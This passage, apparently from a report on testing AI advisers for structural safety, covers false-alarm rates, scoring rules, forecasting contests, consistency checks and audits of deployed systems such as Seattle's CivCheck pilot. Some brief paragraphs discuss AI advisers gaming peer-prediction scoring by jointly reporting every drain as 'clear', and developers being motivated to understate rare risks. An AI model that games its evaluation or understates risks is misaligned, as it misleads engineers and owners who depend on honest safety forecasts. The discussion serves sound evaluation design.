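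Investigations are also slow. The NTSB took 19 months to report on the Florida bridge, and NIST took five years over Champlain Towers South. By then, developers have trained new models on the news coverage. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the file to an existing model soon after a collapse, storing its advice and grading it when the investigators report. They would need the owner's documents within weeks, which lawyers may resist.

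Very few researchers, if any, have published a test of this kind on a language model. The studies described in earlier sections used examination questions, invented cases or, in *Buildrix*, real projects that had not failed. There is therefore no good estimate of how often current models would catch a real failure in advance, or how often they would raise a false alarm about a similar structure that did not fail.

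### Five hundred false warnings

Suppose a test of this kind eventually showed that an adviser had 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, the same as the invented adviser in the first section. About one in 29 of the invented adviser's warnings was correct, but bridge failures are rarer than cracked members were in that example, so a smaller share of the new adviser's warnings would be correct. The table shows the new adviser's results in a test with equal numbers of failures and survivors, and in a region with 10,000 bridges, 5 of which will fail.

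| | 50 failures and 50 survivors | 10,000 bridges, 5 of which will fail |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 45 | 4 or 5 |
| False warnings | 2 or 3 | About 500 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 95% | 0.9% |

The adviser is equally accurate in both columns, but in the region only about one warning in 112 is correct. A tester should therefore report the sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately, so that each owner can combine them with the base rate for its own bridges.

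Whether 500 false warnings are too many depends on the response to each one. If a warning sends an engineer to inspect a joint for an hour, 112 visits for every failure caught may be worthwhile, but if it closes a road, the authorities will soon start ignoring the warnings.

For half the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.045%. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 6,700 files on bridges that stood, with no false warnings, to confirm that rate. Few testers could assemble that many. They would also have to examine each warning, because a warning about a dangerously weak bridge is correct even if the bridge never falls.

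A warning is more likely to be correct if owners consult the adviser only about bridges that already look worrying. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 bridges have growing cracks that nobody can explain, and 4 of the 5 that will fail are among them. With the same accuracy, the adviser would give about 4 true warnings and 5 false ones. But it would probably raise false alarms more often on cracked bridges than on sound ones. If the false-alarm rate were 20% instead of 5%, there would be about 19 false warnings, and only one warning in six would be correct. A reconstruction should therefore include plenty of surviving structures that had alarming cracks.

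## Scoring forecasts before the failure can be observed

Reconstructions test an AI adviser on structures that have already failed. An evaluator can also test the adviser on a structure that is still standing, by asking it to predict what will happen over the coming months and years, with a date and a probability for each prediction. Some of these predictions can be scored long before any failure occurs.

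### Turning a verdict into dated questions

An evaluator can't score the claim "this retaining wall is safe", because almost nothing short of a collapse would clearly prove it wrong. The adviser could instead give probabilities, such as the invented ones below.

| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A crack in the wall opens wider than 3 mm | June 2027 | 10% |
| The top of the wall moves outwards by another 10 mm | December 2027 | 5% |
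| The owner orders a structural repair | December 2029 | 8% |
| The owner closes the road below for safety reasons | December 2029 | 2% |
| The wall collapses | December 2076 | 0.1% |

Each question also needs a rule for settling it that specifies, for example, who will measure the crack and with what instrument. Questions about measurements are better than questions about decisions, since an owner may put off a repair for lack of money or close the road because the adviser predicted a closure. In the second case, the prediction would look accurate even if the wall was sound.

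### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common formulas for grading the forecast are:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, or −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If the adviser forecasts a 10% chance of a wide crack and one appears, the Brier score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score is 2.30. If none appears, the scores are 0.01 and 0.11.

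Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If the event's true probability is q, the average score of someone who says p is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

A score means little without a comparison. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting sunrises is unimpressive. The evaluator should therefore compare the AI's score with the scores of engineers answering the same questions, and with the score of a simple rule, such as using the share of similar walls that cracked last year as the forecast.

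Yes-or-no questions also tell the adviser what to worry about. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses open questions instead. The model gives an answer and its confidence p, and scores −(1 − p)² if the answer is right or −1 − p² if it is wrong. Higher scores are better here. An evaluator could ask where on the wall the next crack will appear, and reward the adviser both for naming the right place and for giving a confidence that matches how likely it is to be right.

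### When the event is one in a thousand

Suppose each of many similar structures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within the period. The table shows the average scores of four forecasters, each of whom uses a single probability for every structure.

| Stated probability of failure | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000 | Infinite |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009998 | 0.0093 |
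| 1 in 1,000 (the true rate) | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001080 | 0.0146 |

The Brier score barely separates a forecast of the true failure rate from a forecast of zero, since their average scores differ by one part in a thousand. The logarithmic score separates them completely, because the penalty when a failure occurs, −ln p, grows without limit as the forecast probability p approaches zero. A forecaster who says zero and sees one failure receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. For the same failure, a forecast of 1 in 1 million would score 13.8 and a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would score 6.9.

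Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, call logarithmic scoring "extremely punitive toward missing tiny-probability events" and suggest it for forecasters of extreme risks. But the penalty applies only if a structure fails. There is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 of these structures fails, and in that case a forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 beats one who gave the true rate of 1 in 1,000 on both scores.

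The penalty may also come too late to matter. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The firm can't pay if it goes bankrupt, so a forecaster who wants the payment should answer zero whatever the risk. The developer of an AI adviser has a similar incentive to understate risk if it expects to withdraw the model decades before the structures fail.

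### Short-term questions linked to the failure

Since the failure itself is so rare, evaluators can break the path to it into steps and score the early ones. One way for a retaining wall to collapse is for its drains to block, water to build up behind it and the wall to lean. The probability of collapse by this route is:

P(drains block) × P(wall leans, if drains block) × P(collapse, if both happen)

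An owner with several hundred walls could score the first two factors within a few years.

It is difficult to choose steps that really lead to the failure. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same problem for threats to humanity, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the final outcome are "elusive". A 2022 tournament on those threats gave 169 people both short-term and long-term questions, partly to find out whether short-term accuracy was related to long-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) did about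 equally well overall on those 38. This result gives no reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's.

Scoring only the early steps can also leave the most important number untested. Two advisers might both correctly predict that 10% of drains will block and that 5% of the affected walls will lean. If one gives a leaning wall a 20% chance of collapse and the other gives it 0.2%, their estimates of the overall risk of collapse are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, but they get the same score on the early steps.

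Questions that begin with "if" bring two more problems. First, an evaluator who asks what will happen if the owner does nothing must cancel the question whenever the owner acts, and owners act on the worst walls. Second, a condition can be confused with a cause. Owners tend to lower a reservoir when a dam is already leaking, so a correct forecast may give a higher chance of serious damage if the owner lowers the reservoir, even though lowering it helps. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, avoid this confusion by asking what would happen if someone took the action immediately and everything else stayed the same. But nobody can observe the same dam both with and without the action.

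According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the AI models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute now uses a computer strategy game to study cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. A simulated dam would allow the same test, but P-Flash's failures in real bedrooms show the risk of relying on simulations alone.

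### Forecasting what an inspection will find

Inspections can check forecasts in days. Before a crew sends a camera down a drain or drills into a slab, the adviser records what it expects them to find. This tests whether the adviser can infer the condition of hidden parts. The reviewers at Oroville made that kind of inference about the rock under the spillway and got it wrong.

Opening up a structure is expensive, but the owner needn't check every forecast. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even when there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. An owner with 200 buried wall anchors could ask for a forecast on each one, then dig up 20 chosen at random. Random selection matters because if the crew dug only where the adviser forecast the highest risk, the owner would learn little about the anchors the adviser had judged sound.

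Instrument readings can supply many more questions. A dam with 50 pressure gauges could produce hundreds a year. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes similar questions generated automatically from published data such as share prices. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute thinks the format may favour AI because it rewards looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates.

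Most monthly readings are close to the previous one, so an adviser that repeats last month's value will usually score well until something changes. The evaluator should compare the adviser with a "same as last month" forecast and report results separately for months with large changes. Hiding the forecasts from inspectors also helps, because they may otherwise search hardest where the adviser expects a defect. Condition ratings are a poor way to decide whether a forecast was right, because bridge inspectors' ratings varied widely in the 2001 American study.

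### Predicting what other experts will conclude

When no measurement can settle a question in time, the evaluator can ask forecasters to predict other people's judgment. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and receives a larger prize for a smaller squared error.

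Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will always model carefully, and expect careful modelling to lead everyone to the same answer, their best choice is to model carefully too.

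In the main experiment, as Lehmann describes it, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks. Some had no reward for accuracy, some earned a proper score against the real outcome, and some earned a score for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first. This is encouraging, but participants probably expected superforecasters to know better than they did, which gave them a strong reason to aim for the truth. Two groups of equal ability might behave differently. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters gave fairly similar estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, though nobody can check those estimates directly.

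A related method scores each forecast against the average of all forecasts. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues tried it on low-probability events, where it improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. This result is the most relevant to structural failures because they are also rare.

The evaluator could ask the adviser to predict what an independent panel will conclude about a structure in five years, with five more years of readings. This would reward the adviser for anticipating new evidence as well as for knowing current opinion.

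An adviser scored on how well it predicts a panel's verdict would also gain from sharing the panel's mistakes. In 2014, an adviser that predicted the verdict of Oroville's reviewers would have scored well, and one that warned about the old borehole records would have scored badly. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem with private information and recommend large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But at Oroville the document was in the owner's files, and reviewers missed it for decades. Their chances of finding it were evidently neither independent nor as high as 10%.

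### Scoring advisers against one another

Peer prediction scores one observer's report against another's, on the idea that two honest observers of the same thing should tend to agree. Suppose two AI advisers look at photographs of drains, 20% of which are blocked. Each adviser reports 80% of the blocked drains and 10% of the clear ones as blocked. The second adviser then has a 57% chance of reporting a blockage if the first reports one, and a 14% chance if the first reports a clear drain. The evaluator converts the first adviser's report into the matching probability and gives that probability a Brier score against the second adviser's report.

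If the second adviser is honest, the first gets its best average score, about 0.149, by being honest too. But if both advisers report every drain as "clear", each scores 0.019, which is far better.

People find such loopholes quickly. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple version of this game many times. They soon settled on false answers that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people for their own answer and how they think others will answer. Most experiments on it told participants that honesty would pay but didn't explain the scoring. Participants became more honest, but this is little evidence that the formula itself works. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is still too weak to recommend them in practice.

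Some evidence suggests that peer prediction can rank language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), three sizes of Llama 3.1 answered questions from 85 domains, and a small Mistral model served as the expert in the scoring. The larger models scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy across domains. These models had not tried to exploit the scoring, but advisers trained on it might learn to. Advisers built on the same model can also agree on a wrong answer without trying to cheat.

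### Checking whether the answers fit together

Some errors can be found before any failure occurs because the adviser's answers contradict each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters against ten logical rules. Three of the rules apply to a dam as follows.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | If failure by 2050 has a 1% chance, no failure by 2050 has 99% |
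| An event is at least as likely as anything that implies it | Failure by 2050 is at least as likely as failure by 2035 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A) | A leak followed by an evacuation has the chance of a leak times the chance of an evacuation if there is a leak |

To measure how serious a violation is, they calculate the profit that someone could be certain of making by betting against the inconsistent answers. If an adviser gives an event probability p and separately gives its opposite probability r, the guaranteed profit is:

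−2 ln[√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)]

An adviser that gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening scores about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing the check. The measure is stricter for probabilities near zero, which suits rare failures. An adviser that gives a dam a 0.1% chance of failing and a 98% chance of not failing scores 0.012 and fails the check. Answers of 50% and 48.1% also add up to 98.1%, but they score only 0.0004.

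Among the systems tested, those that broke the rule about P(A and B) more often also had worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Other rules were much less useful for predicting Brier scores. For the first rule in the table, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the pattern arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, including OpenAI's o1-mini, which failed the first rule more than half the time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that current forecasting systems understand that probabilities add up to 100%.

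A forecaster can easily be consistent without being accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that one that always answers 50% passes several of the checks. When they adjusted a model's answers to satisfy particular rules, its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. An adviser that gives every failure a probability of zero is the worst case for safety, yet it satisfies all three rules in the table perfectly. The checks therefore provide good evidence against an adviser that fails one, but only weak evidence in favour of an adviser that passes.

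### AI results in forecasting contests

AI systems now forecast ordinary public events about as well as the best people. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

Metaculus, the forecasting website behind the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer comparison. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of system matters a great deal.

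In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although teams do better. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

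Good Judgment also objects that, on some questions, the benchmark shows the AI the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. GPT-4.5, an older model, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. This objection matters more for engineering because nobody runs a betting market on a particular retaining wall, so an adviser would have to forecast without a market price.

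### From months to decades

Forecasting contest results are weak evidence of how well someone can predict structural failure because the questions are so different. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Organisers also deliberately avoid rare events. The instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) exclude any question whose answer is almost certainly yes or no. Tetlock and colleagues write that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used events with an estimated chance between 10% and 90%. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how rare events must be before it disappears.

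An owner can measure part of this decline. Old unpublished records allow the evaluator to give an adviser a dam's readings up to 2006 and ask about 2007, 2011 and 2026. The usual measure of skill compares the adviser with a simple rule:

Skill = 1 − (adviser's Brier score / simple rule's Brier score)

If skill fell from 30% at one year to 5% at five years and zero at twenty, the owner would have no reason to trust the adviser's fifty-year forecasts over base rates. If skill persisted at twenty years, that would support the adviser's forecasts of slow processes such as settlement, but it would be weak evidence about earthquakes or sudden changes in a structure's behaviour. A question that resolves once a year would give no warning of the fastest erosion failures, which Brown and Aspinall's panel expected to take less than a day.

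Skill at short-term forecasting is still useful to an owner who can act on the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%, and whether a good forecasting record would have made the warning more persuasive. A dam owner might likewise lower the reservoir on the advice of someone whose last fifty seepage forecasts had been well calibrated, and never learn whether the dam would have failed.

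### A question set for one ageing dam

This example uses an invented earth dam, 30 metres high and 60 years old. A gauge at its foot measures seepage, and surveyors check markers along the top. On January 1, 2027, two AI advisers receive the same drawings and records, and the evaluator stores their forecasts. Adviser A has concerns, while adviser B considers the dam safe. The last column gives the invented outcomes.

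| Event | Deadline | A | B | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seepage exceeds 5 litres per second | June 2027 | 30% | 5% | Yes |
| A camera finds a blockage in one of ten spillway drains chosen by lot | September 2027 | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| A marker on top of the dam sinks by 10 mm | December 2027 | 10% | 5% | No |
| Seepage water carries soil | December 2028 | 10% | 2% | No |
| The owner restricts the water level for safety reasons | December 2029 | 20% | 5% | No |

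By the end of 2029, A has an average Brier score of 0.14 and B has 0.31. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.43 and 0.95. If the five events are independent, the outcomes were about 13 times as probable under A's forecasts as under B's, since exp(5 × (0.95 − 0.43)) ≈ 13.

Most of that advantage comes from the first question. Without it, the ratio falls to about 2, and an unusually wet spring could explain the extra seepage. The owner should therefore ask the same questions about 30 or 40 dams in different river basins before preferring A.

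The evaluator also asks for three numbers that no reading will settle by 2029: the chance of an uncontrolled release of water by 2037, the same chance by 2077, and the ten-year risk that an independent panel will estimate in 2032. Adviser A puts the chance of a release by 2037 at 0.4%. But it has already given a 10% chance that the seepage will carry soil by the end of 2028, and when asked separately, it says that if this happens, the chance of a release by 2037 is 10%. Those two answers imply a risk of at least 10% × 10%, or 1%, by 2037. The evaluator can therefore point out on the first day that at least one of these three answers is wrong.

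Suppose A then raises its answer to 1.2%. Its numbers are now consistent, but the new figure still depends on the estimated 10% chance of a release once soil appears. The only evidence for testing that estimate comes from dams whose seepage has carried soil, and their owners usually intervene. The owner can use A's forecasts to decide how often to read the gauge and when to clear the drains. To estimate the chance of a release, the owner would do better to start from the record of similar dams and ask A to justify any estimate that differs greatly from it.

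## Deployed systems checked against later failures and incident reports

Once an AI adviser is in use, its owner can compare its advice with the failures that follow. This works best for networks of pipes, cables and other small assets, because enough of them fail each year to allow a comparison.

### Manhole fires in Manhattan

Faults in Manhattan's underground electric cables sometimes cause fires and explosions in manholes. In *A process for predicting manhole events in Manhattan*, Rudin, Passonneau and colleagues (2010) ranked 51,219 manholes and similar structures by risk. They withheld one year of records while building the ranking, then checked the ranking against that year's 44 serious events.

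| Part of the ranking | Structures | Serious events | Expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | About 1,020 | 5 (11%) | 0.9 |
| Top 10% | About 5,120 | 9 (20%) | 4.4 |

With a random ranking, each event would have a 10% chance of falling in the top tenth. The chance of catching nine or more of the 44 would then be:

P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(44, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁴⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.028

If the cutoff is 5,000 structures, slightly less than a tenth, the result is 0.024. For the top 2%, the same calculation gives about 0.002. The ranking was therefore very probably better than chance, but 44 events are too few to show precisely how much better. The true share of events in the top tenth could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%.

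An operator could reasonably use such a ranking to decide where to inspect first. It would be a poor basis for declaring the remaining manholes safe, because 35 of the 44 events happened outside the top tenth. Even in the top 2%, only about one in 200 structures had a serious event that year, so most warnings would not be followed by one.

Experts had decided which events counted as serious, so even this test against real failures depended on judgment. If they had classed one of the nine events in the top tenth as minor, the probability of getting such a good result by chance would have risen from 0.028 to 0.06. Experts should therefore classify the events before they see the ranking.

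### Water mains in Syracuse and near Melbourne

Water mains break often enough for researchers to compare a model with simpler methods. Kumar and colleagues trained their Syracuse model on earlier years and tested it on the next three. They judged it by the 52 blocks it ranked highest, 1% of the total, because the city could replace the mains on about that many blocks in three years.

| How the 52 blocks are chosen | Share with a break within three years |
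|---|---|
| At random | 8% |
| Oldest pipes | 10% |
| Most past breaks | 48% |
| Machine-learning model | 62% |

Of the 52 blocks the model picked, 32 had a break. That is almost eight times as many as random choice would find, but only about seven more than a simple count of past breaks would. A city that already keeps repair records would therefore gain much less than the comparison with random choice suggests. The 52 blocks included only 7% of all the blocks that had a break.

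Kumar and colleagues used the same measure to choose the best of several models, so the 62% may be slightly too high. Their field trial avoids this problem. They retrained the model on data up to the end of 2015 and ranked the blocks for 2016 to 2018. By the end of 2017, there had been 33 breaks on the top 52 blocks.

The 33 breaks may have occurred on fewer than 33 of the 52 blocks, because a bad main can break several times. If they all occurred on 20 blocks, 38% of the predictions would have been correct after two years. Another useful figure would be the number of breaks over the same period on the 52 blocks with the most past breaks, which the city could have listed without AI.

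The city was using the ranking during the trial, which may have affected the count. It put leak sensors on the mains ranked most likely to break, and the sensors found leaks that might otherwise have gone unrecorded for a while, which would tend to make the model look better. The city also used the ranking to choose streets where crews would replace all the buried services at once. New mains are less likely to break, so the replacements would make the model look worse.

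Western Water, a utility near Melbourne, has about 400 water main failures a year. Weeraddana, Liang and colleagues (2020) report in *Utilizing Machine Learning to Prevent Water Main Breaks by Understanding Pipeline Failure* that inspecting the riskiest 10% of the utility's pipe length would have found more than 30% of the bursts. But they describe the test inconsistently. According to the text, they calibrated the model on records from 2005 to 2015 and applied it to 2013 to 2016, which would put three of the four test years in the calibration data. According to a caption, every test year came after the training years, which would be a sounder procedure.

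They also report that the ten suburbs they ranked riskiest, out of more than 40, contained over 70% of the bursts. This may partly reflect the size of the suburbs, because they ranked each one by adding up the probabilities for all its pipes, so a suburb can rank high just by having a lot of pipe.

Weeraddana and colleagues' forecast for the following decades assumes that failure rates rise linearly with age, which their tests didn't cover. In Western Water's records, asbestos-cement pipes appeared to fail less often as they aged, but the researchers attributed this to other factors. They predicted 22% more bursts by 2030. A good ranking for 2016 is little evidence for that prediction, which the utility will be able to check in 2030.

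### From burst pipes to collapsed bridges

A model's good record of predicting pipe breaks is most useful as evidence about similar pipes that fail in the same way. It is much weaker evidence about rare collapses, partly because they lack the kind of history that helps predict pipe breaks. In Syracuse, the most informative input was the number of breaks on the same block in the previous five years. Bridges have no comparable record because a collapsed bridge is not patched and put back into service. A model for bridges has to rely on early damage, such as cracks, and on repair records.

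Pipe leaks and bridge collapses may also have different causes. Age, diameter and past breaks help predict where an old pipe will leak, but the gusset plates on the Minneapolis bridge were already too thin when it opened. A model trained only on data about corrosion and wear would have had no basis for flagging them.

The ranking is hard to test because so few bridges fail. In the earlier example of a region with 10,000 bridges, five would fail. A random ranking has an 8% chance of putting at least two of the five in its top tenth, so an evaluator who wants less than a 5% chance of accepting a random ranking would have to require at least three. A ranking as good as the one in Manhattan, whose top tenth holds 20% of failures, would meet that requirement only 6% of the time, so the evaluator would almost certainly fail to confirm that it works.

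Owners can partly test whether a ranking that predicts small failures also predicts severe ones by grouping failures by severity. In Syracuse, the records gave the same label to a crack around a pipe in winter and to a break that made a whole street collapse. If an owner separated them and found that the top tenth of a ranking contained 30% of both the small leaks and the large bursts, it would be reasonable to expect some success with street collapses that start from the same corrosion. If the top tenth contained only 12% of the large bursts, the good result on small leaks would be almost no evidence that the ranking predicts collapses.

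### Running the AI beside the engineers

Most advice about buildings concerns structures that won't fail, so evaluators have to learn from how people use the advice. One option is silent parallel running, in which the AI adviser gets the same cases as the engineers but nobody sees its answers until the engineers have decided. A bad answer then does no harm, and the evaluator knows exactly how many cases the adviser handled.

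Seattle's building department ran a trial close to this in 2025. The city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes the trial of CivCheck, a program that uses AI to read building plans and then applies fixed rules to what it has read. The trial covered houses, townhouses and similar small buildings.

In one test, staff compared CivCheck's findings with their own decisions on 29 applications that had passed intake screening, where they check that an application is complete. They had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting these applications before the applicants corrected them.

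| Staff's reasons for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| CivCheck also found the problem | 48 |
| CivCheck was set up to find the problem but missed it | 7 |
| The problem was outside CivCheck's 34 checks | 35 |

Seattle reports that CivCheck found 87% of the problems it was set up to find (48 of 55). It found 53% of all 90 problems, so an applicant who fixed everything on its list would still have had 42 left. The City of Seattle (2026) acknowledges in a later summary that coverage matters as much as accuracy for applicants.

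CivCheck also flagged the need for four land surveys that are normally compulsory but that staff had used their discretion to waive. In one case the site had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Scoring these results as simply right or wrong would be misleading, because they followed the written rule but not what a sensible reviewer would do.

An earlier test in the same trial covered code compliance. Reviewers examined 57 applications in the normal way, then looked at CivCheck's verdicts on 1,262 checks. CivCheck agreed with their final decisions 91.7% of the time. In 6.4% of checks it passed something the reviewers wanted corrected, and in 1.9% it flagged something needlessly.

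Those percentages aren't enough to calculate CivCheck's sensitivity, which depends on how many checks needed a correction. It missed about 81 corrections. If 200 of the 1,262 checks needed one, its sensitivity was about 60%, and a program that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers 84% of the time. If 400 needed one, its sensitivity was about 80%.

The trial also shows that silence is poor evidence of agreement. Reviewers could comment when they thought CivCheck was wrong, and they commented on 86 of 1,262 checks. The city counted the other 1,176 as implied agreement. But an agreement rate of 91.7% over the same checks means about 105 disagreements, so reviewers must have left at least 19 of them without comment. An evaluator should ask for an explicit verdict on every case.

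Only two of the 67 code checks were structural, and they covered general design criteria and foundation drainage. Another 14 covered fire and smoke, including smoke alarms and the distance between buildings. The trial therefore provides useful evidence about checking routine fire rules for small homes, but hardly any about checking whether a beam is strong enough. According to the City of Seattle, structural reviewers were more doubtful than others that AI could assess complex engineering.

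CivCheck's developers adjusted the program during the trial, and its accuracy improved, so the final version still needs to be tested on new applications. The city has recommended a larger trial, limited to checking that applications are complete. Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* reports that Everett, a city north of Seattle, was expanding its own AI permitting trial in November 2026.

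Vendors' figures can't replace such trials, because a building department needs to know how a program performs on its own applications. Clariti's *What early adopters are learning about AI plan review* advertises 97% accuracy "on code interpretation" for CivCheck, which Clariti acquired during the Seattle trial. That figure doesn't contradict Seattle's 91.7%, because the two measure different things.

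### Estimating what both checkers missed

A comparison with staff can't directly reveal dangers that both the staff and the AI overlooked. If the two work separately, though, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate. Suppose an engineer finds 40 dangerous details in a set of drawings, an AI adviser finds 45, and 36 are on both lists. The adviser has found 36 of the engineer's 40, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all the dangerous details, the total is:

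40 × 45 / 36 = 50

Together the engineer and the AI found 49 dangers, so about one remains. This assumes that a danger the engineer misses is no harder than average for the AI to find. If both tend to miss the same faint cracks, more will remain, so one is best treated as a minimum.

The calculation is useful only if the AI finds real problems that people missed. In Seattle's intake test, CivCheck's only additional findings were the four surveys that staff had deliberately waived. Either staff had caught nearly everything within the scope of what CivCheck checks, or staff and CivCheck had missed the same problems.

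### Auditing advice that engineers accepted

Once engineers start using the AI's answers, silent running is no longer possible. The owner can instead take a random sample of the answers engineers accepted and have someone else redo the work without seeing the AI's advice. Auditors who pick suspicious-looking answers will find more errors per day, but they can't use the result to estimate how often errors occur.

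The sample can still concentrate on the most serious cases, as long as the auditor corrects for this afterwards. Suppose engineers accepted the AI's approval of 1,000 details whose failure could kill someone and 9,000 minor ones. An auditor rechecks 200 of the first group and finds four errors, then rechecks 100 of the second and finds one. The estimated total is:

4 × (1,000/200) + 1 × (9,000/100) = 20 + 90 = 110 errors

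Dividing the five errors by the 300 audited answers gives 1.7%, while the corrected estimate is 1.1%. The estimate of 90 minor errors is very rough because it is based on a single error. If the auditor had found no errors among the 200 serious cases, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 1.5%, or 15 dangerous approvals among the 1,000.

Some of these audits should include a site visit, in case the AI and the auditor are both relying on an outdated drawing. Auditors should also examine some of the advice engineers rejected, because an engineer may have overruled a correct warning.

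### Confidential reports of software errors

Many errors come to light only because someone notices them and tells others. UK engineers can report them to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), which the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) set up in 2005. The scheme accepts near misses as well as collapses. According to an IStructE introduction, it uses confidential reporting methods that NASA developed for aviation, so that people can report a problem without worrying about colleagues, clients or insurers. ICE's *CROSS-UK named as the official voluntary occurrence reporting system for building safety* says CROSS will run the official voluntary system until at least 2028, independently of the regulator that appointed it.

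CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports, and those about conventional software are the nearest precedent for what AI advisers might do. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a house where the upper and lower walls did not line up, so a concrete slab had to carry the load between them. To save time, the designer represented the masonry walls in the computer model as slim concrete ones. The software treated these as stiff beams that helped support the load. The slab was built with less than half the reinforcement it needed, and it cracked.

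Nobody had questioned the model, checked its results by hand or asked an independent engineer to review it. The software correctly solved a problem that had been set up wrongly, as also happened when Liu and colleagues saw a language model add a support that wasn't there.

Other reports trace errors to different points in the process:

| Report | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) | Wrong data in the program's own library of steel shapes |
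| CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) | An old program that may give unsafe results |
| Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs for low-rise domestic extensions* | Designers, often unqualified, who told the program that something held a beam steady along its length when nothing did |
| CROSS's *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance* (2026) | A possible mistake in a published worked example |

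A mistake in published guidance could mislead a language model and also end up in the answer key used to test it.

Evaluators can turn such reports into tests. For the slab, they could give an AI adviser the drawings of a similar house with different dimensions and check whether it represents the masonry walls as masonry rather than concrete. They should also include a safe version of the house whose walls really are concrete.

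Makers of conventional software also publish lists of known errors. Bentley's *STAAD.Pro 22.01.00.39* lists a serious error in the program's deflection check, the first version affected and the version that fixed it. An engineer can use the list to find old designs that need rechecking. AI developers could publish similar lists of known kinds of wrong answer, but a firm could act on them only if it had recorded which model version gave each piece of advice.

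### Reports without a count of uses

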